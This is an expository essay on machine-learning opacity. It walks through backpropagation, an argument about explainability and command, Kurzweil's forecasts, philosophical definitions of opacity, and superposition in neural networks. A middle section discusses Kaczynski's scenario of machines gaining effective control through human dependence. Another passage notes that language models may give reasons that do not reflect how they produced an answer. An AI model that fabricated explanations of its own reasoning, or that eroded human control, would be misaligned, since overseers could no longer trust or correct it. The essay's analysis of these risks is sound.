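# Whether machine learning can become too opaque to explain or command, and what explainability requirements can preserve

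## Learning from data and the argument about opacity

Machine learning is a way of building computer systems that work out their own rules from data or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The result is a model, a fixed calculation whose numbers, called parameters, were set by the learning process. Systems that recognise faces, translate text or hold conversations are mostly models of this kind. Anyone with access to a model can print out its parameters, but if the model is large, nobody can tell from them why a given input leads to a given output. This inability to know the steps or reasons between input and output is usually called opacity.

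One long-running argument holds that opacity is inherent in learning from data. On this view, as machine learning improves, people become less able to explain or command what the machines do, and a society that insists on explanations will have to give up much of the benefit. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil set out much of this argument in 1999. Judging it requires some understanding of how a learned rule works internally.

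### A written rule and a learned one

Suppose a bank refuses a loan whenever the applicant's debts exceed half of a year's income. A programmer can write that rule in one line. If an applicant earns 40,000 a year and owes 30,000, the bank can explain the refusal in one sentence. If the bank wants to be more lenient, it can change "half" to "two thirds" and know beforehand which additional applicants will qualify.

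A bank that uses machine learning starts with records of old loans, each listing the borrower's income, debts and eventual repayment or default. It runs a program that adjusts a model until the model's outputs match the records. The model is often a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units loosely patterned on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights (the model's parameters), adds up the products and passes on a result.

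An invented network with six weights is small enough to work through by hand. Its two inputs are income and debt, in tens of thousands. Two middle units, A and B, each add up their weighted inputs and pass on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. One output unit combines their results, and an output above 0.5 means "refuse". The starting weights are arbitrary.

The network receives the earlier applicant's income of 4 and debt of 3. Unit A gives 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.0, and unit B gives 0.4 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0. The output is 0.3 × 2.0 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.4, so the bank would grant the loan. But according to the records, this borrower defaulted, so the correct output was 1 and the network's output was 0.6 too low.

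In the training step, the error is half the square of that gap, or 0.18. For each weight, the training program computes a slope, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight rose a little. It then updates each weight by subtracting the slope times a small step size, a rule taught in Stanford's neural networks course CS231n. For the weight from debt to unit A, the slope is the gap (−0.6) times the weight from A to the output (0.3) times the debt (3), or −0.54. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.027. The program computes all six slopes by working from the output back towards the inputs, which is why the procedure is called backpropagation.

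| Connection | Weight before | Slope of the error | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income to A | 0.200 | −0.72 | 0.236 |
| Debt to A | 0.400 | −0.54 | 0.427 |
| Income to B | 0.400 | 0.48 | 0.376 |
| Debt to B | −0.200 | 0.36 | −0.218 |
| A to output | 0.300 | −1.20 | 0.360 |
| B to output | −0.200 | −0.60 | −0.170 |

With the new weights the same applicant scores 0.66, a refusal. Real training repeats this step over a great many records. (For a second example with a slightly different kind of unit, Schiendorfer (2020), in *a worked example of backprop*, starts from a network that gives 0.73 where the target is 1 and 0.12 where the target is 0.)

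In a network this small, a person can still work out what happened by multiplying the weights through, as long as both middle units are above zero. The whole network amounts to 0.16 × debt − 0.02 × income before the step and roughly 0.19 × debt + 0.02 × income after it. The network now gets this applicant right, but it has also begun to count a higher income slightly *against* people, a rule no banker would have written. More records would probably correct that, but nobody could have spotted it from the 0.66 alone. No weight in the table stands for "half of income", so a manager who wants a more lenient policy has no single number to change.

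Neural networks are too large for this kind of checking. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), the roboticist Hod Lipson put a typical neural network at millions of parameters. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote of billions of weights, and the large language models behind today's chatbots are much larger than the networks of that time. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take about 32 years. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) points out that people cannot hold so many parameters in short-term memory while they try to reconstruct how the model got from input to output.

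A network also spreads what it has learned over many connections, so its numbers don't divide neatly by topic the way a conventional database keeps each item in its own place. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, told Scientific American that looking for one item in a network is like asking where in the brain the first digit of your phone number is stored.

### Three senses of "autonomous"

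People often call this sort of learning autonomous, and they can mean up to three things by it.

In the loan example, "autonomous" means only that nobody wrote the rule. People still chose the records, the layout of the network and the error to reduce, and they wrote the training program, which stays the same while the weights change. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, used this distinction to resolve the apparent paradox that a machine's rules can change even though they fix everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules that change are less sweeping and only temporary, while the rules that govern the learning stay fixed. From here on, "autonomous learning" has this modest sense unless the context adds more.

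In a stronger sense, the system also learns without answers supplied by people, such as the record of who had defaulted that the bank's network needed. A language model gets most of its training from text prediction, in which the program hides the next word of a text, the model guesses it, and the guess is checked against the actual word. In self-play, a program plays a game such as Go against itself, and the rules determine who won. Yampolskiy writes that, given enough data and computing power, superhuman performance requires "zero human knowledge". That is a little too strong, since people wrote the texts and the rules of Go.

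Turing reasoned that if a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A win at the end of a long game gives the learner a single "yes", and training has to develop everything else from that. So it isn't surprising that *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes the results of machine learning as opaque to both users and programmers, especially when the learning is less supervised.

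In the third sense of autonomy, AI systems do part of the work of building AI. They write some of the training code, produce some of the examples and grade some of the answers from which the next model learns. Turing expected something like this in a 1947 lecture, reprinted in Copeland's collection *The Essential Turing*. He called the people who would plan a computer's instructions its "masters", and thought they were liable to lose their jobs to it, because a machine could take over any technique that had become routine. He also thought they might resist by making their work seem mysterious and using "well chosen gibberish". Autonomy of this kind could extend opacity from the model to the process that made it if people stop reading the code, although the code would still be text that they could read.

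### The argument in five premises

Two terms need fixing first. An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output, given to a particular person for a particular purpose. To command a system is to be able to instruct it, foresee what it will do, correct it and stop it. The argument then goes:

1. The most capable systems learn for themselves.
2. What they learn is not in a form people can read.
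3. As learning becomes more efficient, the gap between what systems do and what people can explain widens.
4. People cannot command what they cannot explain.
5. Requiring explanations gives up the gains.

Therefore society must lose either command or the gains.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the best systems are unreadable. A society must then either use them anyway and lose command of them (premise 4), or insist on explanations and lose the benefit (premise 5). Premise 3 adds that this dilemma gets worse with time, but the dilemma doesn't strictly depend on it.

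Premise 1 is an empirical claim about which methods perform best. Turing expected teaching a machine to be faster than programming it by hand. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might produce a program that could pass for a person in conversation. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto entered a competition to classify photographs from a database of 1.2 million, and their many-layered network far surpassed every other approach. But some of the researchers in Scientific American's account held that more transparent methods may work well on problems that already come as a set of abstract facts, and fall behind at perception, where the system must extract the facts from raw data. A loan file is closer to a set of abstract facts than a photograph is.

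Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because learning from data does not always produce an unreadable model. In 2009 Lipson and the computational biologist Michael Schmidt presented Eureqa, a program that combines mathematical building blocks such as plus, minus and sine by trial and error until it has a formula that fits the data. It rediscovered laws of Newtonian physics from data on pendulums, without being given those laws. Its models usually have about a dozen parameters, and a physicist can read them. Premise 2 is therefore about particular kinds of model, above all neural networks with many layers. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) locates the central difficulty in the features such networks learn, which people cannot readily interpret. Whether a given model fits premise 2 is an empirical question, once someone has decided what "read" means and who the reader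 is.

The premise is as old as the idea of a learning machine. Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Earlier in the same paper, he wanted to allow for engineers who build a machine that works but cannot satisfactorily describe how. The paper is his earliest published statement of the point, but he had come close to it in his 1947 lecture, which remained unpublished in his lifetime, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. In the lecture, he imagined a machine that rewrites its own instructions until they had "altered out of all recognition" but still gets the results its makers wanted, possibly much more efficiently. He was already linking unreadability to efficiency, which is an early form of premise 3.

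Premise 3 is also empirical, but it is harder to test because it compares two things that both change. Models become more capable, and methods for explaining them may improve too. The premise holds only if capability grows faster than the methods improve. Much of the support for it so far is informed opinion. Lipson told Scientific American that people were "definitely losing ground to these algorithms". According to *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), much of the field's progress has made systems harder for people to trace and understand. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* adds a reason that has little to do with the limits of the human mind. Networks often keep improving with more data and computing power, so developers have less need to find out why they work. If that is right, part of the gap between capability and explanation comes from neglect, and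 more effort could close that part.

Premise 4 is the most conceptual of the five, because much depends on what counts as command. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer a Humvee when the vehicle came to a bridge and suddenly swerved. He grabbed the wheel. He could not find the fault by inspecting the network, but by testing its responses to many images he worked out that it had been using the grass at the roadside to find the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass. He had not foreseen the swerve, but he could stop the vehicle and find out what needed correcting without being able to interpret the network's weights. Turing's sentence about the ignorant teacher allows for this, since it adds that the teacher may still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent.

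Testing a system from outside, however, does not guarantee that people can predict what it will do. Turing also described a small program of his on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) grants that people can usually constrain or switch off an opaque system that stays under full human control. It then considers the same system inside an autonomous weapon (one that selects and engages targets by itself, regardless of how it learned), where a mistaken engagement may be impossible to foresee. Premise 4 looks much stronger for foreseeing what a system will do than for stopping it, and stronger for a weapon than for a car with a driver.

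Yampolskiy illustrates premise 5 with a network that weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred with their weights is no use to anyone, and one that names the top two leaves out 98 others that contributed and without which the decision might have gone the other way. He argues that a system limited to decisions it could explain would not make the best ones. How much worse its decisions would be is an empirical question, and the measurements conflict. *NeuroRule* (2026), which presents a method for evolving readable rules that account for a neural network's behaviour, calls the trade-off between performance and explainability a common observation and reports results that challenge it, though the rules did lose accuracy when the method had only synthetic data to work from. The premise also raises a conceptual question, because how much decision quality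 suffers depends on what kind of explanation is required. Accounting fully for all hundred facts is much harder than giving the two that would have changed the decision.

Any one of the premises can be false while the others are true. If premise 4 is false, people can use unreadable systems and stay in command of them, as they do with other people, whose brains they cannot read either. If premise 5 is false, they can insist on explanations and keep the gains. If only premise 3 is false, the dilemma is real but need not get worse. A premise can also be true for some uses and false for others, in which case the "must" in the conclusion is too strong. A rule that banks must explain loan refusals does not affect photo search, and it does not make lending decisions less accurate if readable rules predict default as well as a network does.

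## What Kurzweil predicted

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil wrote that people have trouble interpreting what pattern-recognition machines learn. He knew the problem at first hand, having spent about twenty-five years building such machines. His companies had sold software that read print in any typeface, a machine that read books aloud to blind people, and a program that took dictation. The problem was a side issue in the book, which a reviewer in The New York Review of Books took to be an extended reflection on Moore's Law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles every year or two.

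The book mixes reporting with forecasting, and it's easy to quote one as the other. Most of the first eight chapters describe computing as it stood in 1999. The last four are set in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and Kurzweil writes them in the present tense. Many chapters end with a conversation between him and a fictional reader called Molly, who lives through the whole century. She speaks several of the most quotable lines about machines and human understanding.

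### What he observed in 1999

In chapter 4 Kurzweil calls automatic learning the "holy grail" of his field. Machines would gather knowledge from the world by themselves, starting with the Web. He thought that two methods, neural networks and evolutionary algorithms, already made this possible in essence. An evolutionary algorithm starts from random candidate solutions, keeps the ones that score best, copies them with small random changes and repeats. In his example, a million random sets of rules for trading shares compete on past market data for a hundred thousand generations.

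He adds that such knowledge is "difficult to interpret". A network may recognise Sally's face very well, but nothing in it states that it does so by her deep-set eyes and narrow, upturned nose. A network that has learned to spot good middle-game chess moves cannot explain its reasoning either.

He says the same of people, whose memory of a chair or a friend's face is also spread over many connections. A child who plays baseball learns to step back when the ball rises out of her field of view, but she couldn't tell you the rule. Kurzweil compares memory to a hologram. If you cut a hologram in half, each half still shows the whole picture, only less sharply. Memory similarly survives the constant loss of nerve cells. If he's right, opacity comes with a useful way of storing information and isn't just the result of careless design.

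The book's strongest statement of this kind comes from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two pioneers of artificial intelligence whom Kurzweil quotes. They thought that the systems doing most of the brain's work "must, by their very character" keep the rest of the brain from knowing much about them. They present this as a necessity, but they are writing about brains. Kurzweil uses the weaker word "difficult" for learned knowledge in machines, which leaves room for somebody to find a way.

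Kurzweil's observation about chess wasn't new in 1999. Turing had written about the ignorant teacher half a century earlier, and Michie (1985) described two people, Berliner and Day, who were so upset by a chess program's play that they wanted to ask it for its strategy. Neither the program nor its author could tell them, and the answer to every question was "It's in the table." The table held complete information about what to play but nothing about goals, risks or themes, the terms in which chess masters think. Because the program only looked up its moves, it shows that a system can be unable to explain itself without having learned anything from data. Other strong chess machines were well understood. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second, but OODA Loop's *We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem* points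 out that its makers had programmed the method directly and everyone knew what it was doing. Kurzweil's remark applies to a chess network that learned from examples.

The hope that machines would learn from the Web has come true almost literally with language models, though people still choose and filter the text. Kurzweil knew this kind of work from his company's speech recognition, which needed thousands of hours of recordings and millions of words of text. He said that supplying a network's education was usually the most strenuous part of the engineering. He overestimated the role of evolutionary algorithms, as most of the progress since has come from neural networks.

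Large networks are still "difficult to interpret". The claim that a network cannot explain its reasoning needs more care now, because a language model will give reasons when asked, but those reasons may not describe what produced the answer. This problem did not arise with a chess network from 1999. Kurzweil came close to identifying it in chapter 5, where he predicted that machines that could read and learn by themselves would, like people, be "good at faking it" outside their areas of expertise. Chatbots that invent references fit that description, and I count it among his best predictions.

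Chapter 5 also contains his reason for moving away from systems that people can read. In the 1970s researchers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and writing their knowledge down as rules. One of these, MYCIN, advised doctors on meningitis, and Kurzweil prints one of its rules. The rule gives a 50 percent chance that the fungus cryptococcus is one of the causes if the patient has fungal meningitis, the stained sample showed no organisms, the patient's defences are not compromised, the patient has visited a region where a certain other fungus is common, the patient is Black, Asian or Indian, and a test for cryptococcus did not come back positive. In a study he cites, MYCIN's advice was at least as good as the doctors'. A doctor who reads this rule can see that it takes the patient's race into account and can ask whether it should.

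Kurzweil had two objections to building machines this way. Feeding in knowledge rule by rule is slow, and experts mostly don't know how they reach their decisions, so they can't dictate the rules. Knowledge also has too many exceptions. Minsky's example was that birds can fly, unless they are penguins, or dead, or have their feet stuck in cement. Machines would therefore have to learn for themselves. This argument supports premise 1 (that the most capable systems learn for themselves), and it rests on people's inability to explain how they decide. It works well for recognising a face, where nobody can state the rule, but less well for meningitis, where by his own account the written rules worked.

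Kurzweil admits that researchers often haven't mastered the problems their programs solve, and that more often the programs "are teaching us the solutions rather than the other way around". Researchers at General Electric used evolutionary algorithms to design jet engines with more than a hundred variables and dozens of constraints, and the designs met the constraints more precisely than conventional methods had. An engineer can test such an engine without knowing why the program produced that shape.

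Testing also catches some of the surprises. The computer scientist John Koza described a program that evolved a way of stacking blocks that met every condition but took 2,319 moves, because none of the conditions favored using fewer. As with Pomerleau's Humvee, people could correct the fault without understanding the program's inner workings. Here they only had to add a condition, and the fault could not have hurt anyone.

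### What he forecast for 2029 and 2099

2029 is still about three years away, so any assessment of his forecasts for that year is provisional. His dates deserve some caution anyway, because his chapter on 2009 has people dictating most of their text to computers, which they did not do that year.

| Forecast for 2029 | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automated agents learn without people spoon-feeding them | Largely true, though people choose the material and judge some of the answers |
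| Computers have read all available literature and multimedia | Partly true; models have taken in much of the public Web, but a great deal remains private or on paper |
| Machines create significant new knowledge with little or no human intervention | Partly true; AI systems produce new results, especially in mathematics, but mostly on questions that people set |
| Neural networks do most of the computing, and many of them copy decoded regions of the brain | Right about the importance of networks, wrong so far about the copying |
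| People cannot disengage from machine intelligence | True of computers in general; most institutions could still drop AI models, at a price |
| Virtual magistrates make most of the decisions in their courts | Not true; some judges use AI tools, but people decide the cases |

The magistrates come up in a conversation with Molly. She holds a patent on an invention that really belongs to George, her artificial companion, who has no legal standing to own one. An industry group has challenged the patent, and the case will go before a virtual magistrate who is an expert in the technology. Officially the magistrates act for a human judge, but they make most of the decisions. Molly thinks there is no choice, because the issues are too complicated and the process would otherwise take too long.

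Kurzweil does not forecast opaque justice in this scene. He presents the dispute as complicated, but nothing suggests that the magistrate cannot give reasons, and Molly is pleased with the system. If anyone has lost command, it is the judge, who answers for rulings that he did not make and perhaps could not have made. Clear written reasons for every ruling would help him only if he had the time and knowledge to check them.

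In the same chapter, no one effectively resists the machines' growing abilities. People built them to be subservient, so they have never looked threatening, and by the time anyone might object, people realise that civilisation can't do without them. Kurzweil does include one small worry. Molly has heard of microscopic patrol robots that resisted the protocols for communicating with them, which "did set off a few alarms".

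Kurzweil forecasts that by 2099 people without brain implants will be unable to participate meaningfully in discussions with people who have them. Molly, who by then exists as software, tells him that even for unenhanced humans, "almost nothing is truly beyond your comprehension". She adds that other primates could not claim this. Both statements can be true, since a person might understand any single idea, given time and a patient teacher, and still be far too slow to follow the conversation.

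Molly doesn't stick to her view, however. She has written a symphony with musical structures that an unenhanced listener could never follow. When Kurzweil asks her to explain a point about copying minds, she tells him that he wouldn't understand. He reminds her of what she said earlier, and she concedes that she'll have to think about it more. Kurzweil leaves open whether machines will pass beyond human understanding, so anyone who cites the 2099 chapter for either answer is presenting only one side of his argument. The forecast can't be tested in 2026 because it concerns people with implants that nobody has built yet.

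### The passage by Kaczynski

The book's most famous passage on machines and control was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. Kurzweil reprints several paragraphs by him near the end of chapter 8, under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge". Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, and asks what happens if the machines make their own decisions.

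In his account, society grows more complex and machines grow more intelligent, so people let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better. Each step is sensible by itself, and at no point do people hand over power or machines seize it. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently, and "the machines will be in effective control". People can't switch the machines off because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

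Kaczynski also considers the case in which people keep control. He thinks a tiny elite will then command the large systems, leaving everyone else at its mercy. Explanations that satisfied the elite would not help the rest.

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the passage widely known. He received part of the unpublished book when he met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. Joy (2000) recalls in *Why the future doesn't need us* that readers learn Kaczynski wrote the passage only when they turn the page, and that he began handing the book to friends to watch their reactions. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane, and one of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter, but Joy still saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

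Joy worried most about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that could copy themselves, because these could multiply out of control, unlike a bomb, which goes off once. He did remark that changes to a complex system spread in ways that are hard to predict, but his essay contains little warning about machines too opaque to understand.

Kaczynski wrote the passage, but it is easy to credit it to Kurzweil because his book does not name the author at the top. Kurzweil's own position was mixed. He was surprised by how much of Kaczynski's manifesto he agreed with, and when Molly's earlier self asks whether people already depend on machines in this way, he answers that they do, though the machines are not yet intelligent enough for the rest of the scenario to follow. He disagreed with Kaczynski's remedy of giving up technology and returning to nature, because he thought there was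 too little nature left and too many people. He believed that the gains were worth the risk, but admitted that he could not easily demonstrate this.

Kaczynski's argument resembles premise 4, that people cannot command what they cannot explain, but in his story people lose control because they can no longer do without the machines or make the decisions themselves. That could happen even if people could inspect every step the machines took. The early part of this drift is visible in 2026, for example when programmers accept machine-written code without reading it closely because it usually works. The last part, in which switching the machines off would be suicide, is still a forecast.

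### Merging with the machines

In chapter 8, Kurzweil argues that automation removes jobs at the bottom of the skill ladder and creates new ones at the top, and that people have kept up by spending more on education. He predicts that the new jobs will eventually require more skill than any education can provide. His remedy is for humans to merge with their technology, which he concludes is the only way for the species to keep pace.

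He made this the centre of his later work. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, had ended with machines whose intelligence nobody could tell apart from a person's, and he had found it hard to see past that point. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), the sequel to his 1999 book, describes a coming period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The change would seem to tear history apart, but only to "unenhanced biological humanity". People who had merged with the machines would be part of the change.

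This plan depends on humans being able to understand their own intelligence, which conflicts with the opacity argument. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had wondered whether human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's brain is. Kurzweil replied that researchers had already modelled neurons and sizeable regions of the brain, and that human intelligence is just above the level needed to understand and extend itself. He predicted that "we will fully understand human thinking". In the 1999 book, he also predicted that by 2099 scientists would have scanned and understood every region of the brain, and that machines would run on improved versions of what they found.

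Kurzweil expected machines to surpass unaided people, but he also expected much of their intelligence to come from brains that scientists had decoded, so that understanding would advance along with capability. He therefore did not assert premise 3, the claim that the gap between what systems do and what people can explain widens as learning improves. Developers instead made networks larger and gave them more data, and the networks became capable before anyone had worked out how the brain produces intelligence. In this respect, the AI of 2026 is more opaque than the AI he forecast.

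Chapter 4 gives a reason to doubt that merging with machines would make them easier to explain. If people cannot say how they catch a ball because the skill is spread over countless connections, then attaching an artificial network to the brain would give them more skills they cannot explain. An implant might help someone reach a better decision without making her better able to say why she reached it. In the 2029 chapter, Molly's implant digests information before passing it on to her, so she has to trust its selection. Even in Kurzweil's own story, the merged minds don't fully understand the system they run on. In 2099, when Molly lives on the Web, she mentions that nine tenths of its capacity once vanished and that nobody ever gave an adequate explanation.

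Premise 5, that requiring explanations gives up the gains, is even harder to find in Kurzweil's discussion of learning. He comes closest in a remark about investment, where he thought it would soon be clear that leaving such choices to unaided people was a mistake, because programs would spot opportunities that analysts saw late or never. That remark is about who decides better and doesn't address what a client would lose by asking for reasons. In his example, each competing program is a set of triggers for buying and selling shares. If the winning set is short enough, the fund manager can show the client which trigger led to a sale.

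## What makes a learned system opaque

Kurzweil's fund manager can point to the trigger behind a sale because the winning program is a list of triggers. Nobody can do the same with a large neural network. Premise 2 of the opacity argument is that, in general, what the most capable systems learn is not in a form people can read. Whether that is true depends on what reading a model would involve. Philosophers of science took up a similar question about computer simulations before deep neural networks became common.

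### Humphreys's definition

Much of that work starts from a definition by Paul Humphreys (2009). In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, he called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge.) He called a process essentially opaque, a stronger condition, if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. He thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque, since no human can examine and justify every calculation behind a simulation.

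On this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and a person, so no system is opaque in itself, as *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out. A bank's loan program may be opaque to the applicant but clear to the programmer. Opacity can also end as the person learns more. Essential opacity can't end that way, and the opacity argument needs something close to it. If more study would make the best systems understandable, society would face a research problem rather than a permanent choice between keeping command of them and gaining their benefits.

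Following every step of a long calculation is logically possible, since it involves no contradiction. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose a common-sense reading of "impossible", based on what a person with limited time and mental capacity can do. She must be able to both access and check each step. By this test, a network with a billion weights is essentially opaque to her, since just reading them would take decades, while the six-weight loan network is not.

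But suppose that one output requires about a billion multiplications. Ten thousand clerks who each did one every ten seconds, day and night, would finish in under two weeks. Each would have confirmed that some multiplications were right, but nobody would know why the applicant was refused. Creel makes a similar criticism of Humphreys in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. She argues that people can study a calculation after it has finished, so the obstacle is its size rather than the computer's speed. Even if they could check all of it by hand, they might still not see how the steps work together or how much each one contributed.

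The definition also leaves open which elements are relevant. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) shows that this choice affects whether a simulation counts as opaque. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate in a given year, there are few enough for scientists to look at each, and the simulation isn't opaque. If the elements are single additions in the computation, there are far too many to know, but it's doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

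His version fits the opacity argument better than hand-checking does, because people who want to command a system need to know why it does what it does and rarely need to verify its arithmetic. Its drawback is that "difficult" sets no threshold beyond which a system counts as unreadable, while premise 2 is worded as if there were one.

### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016. A company or state may keep a system secret. The person affected may lack the training to understand it. Or the calculation itself may not match human reasoning, because learning adjusts a huge number of quantities together while people think in a few meaningful terms at a time.

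American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary, though its documentation indicates that it is simple enough to follow. A system can also be opaque without being secret. Anyone can download the weights of an openly released language model, but having them doesn't explain why the model answered as it did.

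*Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer, 2020) describes a hypothetical complete theory of cancer, as rigorous as the best theories in physics. The theory would be highly mathematical, and specialists could derive statements from it. Ordinary doctors would find it opaque because they lack the training, and no simple translation into English would capture it.

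Even a trained programmer may not understand a learned system that is disclosed as ordinary source code. In *Position Paper*, Juliano (2019) proposes machine learning that writes its models as human-readable programs, but he expects the first ones to be incomprehensible. The functions in his mock-up have names of sixteen random-looking characters, and their inputs are called _0, _1, _2 and so on. A programmer could trace the calculation without knowing what any quantity stood for.

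Burrell's sources of opacity are obstacles to a person's understanding. Creel asks what there is to know about a system, and considers only skilled people with full access. She separates knowledge of the algorithm (the rule the whole system follows), the code (how the program carries out that rule) and the run (what happened on a particular machine with particular data). A person can have any one of these without the others.

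| Knowledge of | How it can fail | In a trained neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | A climate model accumulates local fixes that make it work for no principled reason | Engineers know the rule for learning, but seldom the rule that the network learned |
| The code | A ready-made function treats the data differently from what the programmer expected | The code is readable, but the weights do most of the work |
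| The run | Cosmic rays flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon | Engineers can record every value if they keep the inputs |

The run includes the input data, which matters for programs like COMPAS. If police arrest one group more often for the same offences, a risk score that counts earlier arrests will carry that bias into sentencing. Creel notes that a defendant could read the entire formula without finding the bias, because it comes from how the data was produced.

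A system can be opaque in these ways without machine learning. People wrote the climate models, and also the simulations of hot plasma that astronomers use to interpret the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Doboszewski and Elder judge those simulations opaque because the modellers don't fully understand why they succeed and fail where they do. A machine-learning method trained on the simulations would inherit this opacity, which, at least in these cases, is a bigger worry than the opacity of the learned part.

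### What opacity is not

Secrecy can make a system opaque, but a system can be opaque without it. Complexity and unpredictability are also easy to confuse with opacity.

A program that sorts a million names alphabetically takes millions of steps, more than anyone will check by hand, but a student can understand why the list comes out sorted because one short argument covers every step. Durán and Formanek allow for this kind of shortcut. Someone who knows how a basic adding circuit works may take its result as justified each time without re-examining its parts. Complexity makes a system opaque only when no such shortcut is available. Julian Newman, a critic they discuss, thinks that well-built software always provides shortcuts because its developers divide it into modules with known functions. Even if that is true of software, training does not divide a network into labelled modules.

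Opacity is different from unpredictability. People can see how the balls in a lottery machine tumble and drop, but they can't predict which will come out next. With a network that reads handwritten postcodes, the postal service can predict nearly all the outputs, because they're nearly always the correct digits, without knowing how the network works them out from the handwriting.

### How a network stores what it learns

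The mismatch between machine calculation and human reasoning begins with how a neural network stores what it learns. The network learns features, which are properties of the input that help it do its task, and spreads each feature over many of its weights. According to Emmert-Streib and colleagues, this representation is more powerful in practice than symbols and rules but is no longer human-readable.

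Some units in a neural network stand for a single feature, so a researcher can label them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that such units seem to be rare in large language models, and that many units respond to several unrelated things. The paper studies one possible reason, called superposition, in very small networks trained on artificial data. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions (the number of units in a layer).

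The smallest case fits on paper. Suppose a layer has two units, P and Q, and the network needs to keep track of three features of a text: whether it mentions a bridge, whether it is in French and whether it contains computer code. Two units can be drawn as the two axes of a flat map, and each feature is then an arrow on that map. Only two arrows can be at right angles to each other, so the network spaces the three evenly, at 120 degrees:

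- bridge: P = 1, Q = 0
- French: P = −0.5, Q = 0.87
- code: P = −0.5, Q = −0.87

The network stores a text by adding the arrows of the features present in it. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the total with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying the two P values, multiplying the two Q values and adding the results. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1. The dot product of the bridge and French arrows is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other pairs also give −0.5. Each reading therefore equals the strength of its own feature minus half the combined strength of the other two, and this unwanted subtraction is called interference.

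The remedy is to pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, as the middle units of the loan network did.

| Text | Raw readings (bridge, French, code) | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bridge at full strength, French at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Bridge and French | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

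When one feature is present, the network recovers every value perfectly. When two are present, it underestimates both or loses the weaker one, and when all three are present, it loses them all. The scheme is therefore worthwhile only if the features seldom occur together. If each appears independently in one text in a hundred, two or more appear together in about 3 texts in 10,000. A network that left out the code feature and stored the other two at right angles would make errors on every text containing code, or 100 in 10,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general conditions: only a few features may be active at once, and the task must tolerate small errors. It adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need directions that overlap less with others.

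A researcher who examined the units one by one would see P rise when the text mentions a bridge and fall when it is in French or contains code. Q would rise for French and fall for code. Neither unit has a sensible label, even though the network represents three sensible features.

Real layers have thousands of units, and in that many dimensions a very large number of feature directions can be almost at right angles, so each pair interferes far less than in two dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes such a network as a compressed version of a larger imaginary network with one unit per feature. This idea, called superposition, is still a hypothesis about large models. Units that respond to several features are weak evidence for it, because they also arise without superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes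 of units P and Q, both units respond to both features, but the features don't interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions of the features and ignores how individual units behave.

The example also suggests a limit to this kind of opacity. Anyone who knows the three arrows can get as much information from the layer as the rest of the network can. The obstacle is finding the arrows, and researchers have had partial success with that in real language models. The layer does lose some information. Bridge and French at half strength produce exactly the same P and Q as bridge and French at full strength with code at half, so nobody could tell from P and Q which text went in. But whatever the network does next depends only on P and Q, so explaining it doesn't require the lost information.

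### Four hard cases

A definition of opacity should give sensible answers about systems that are large but simple, or small but strange.

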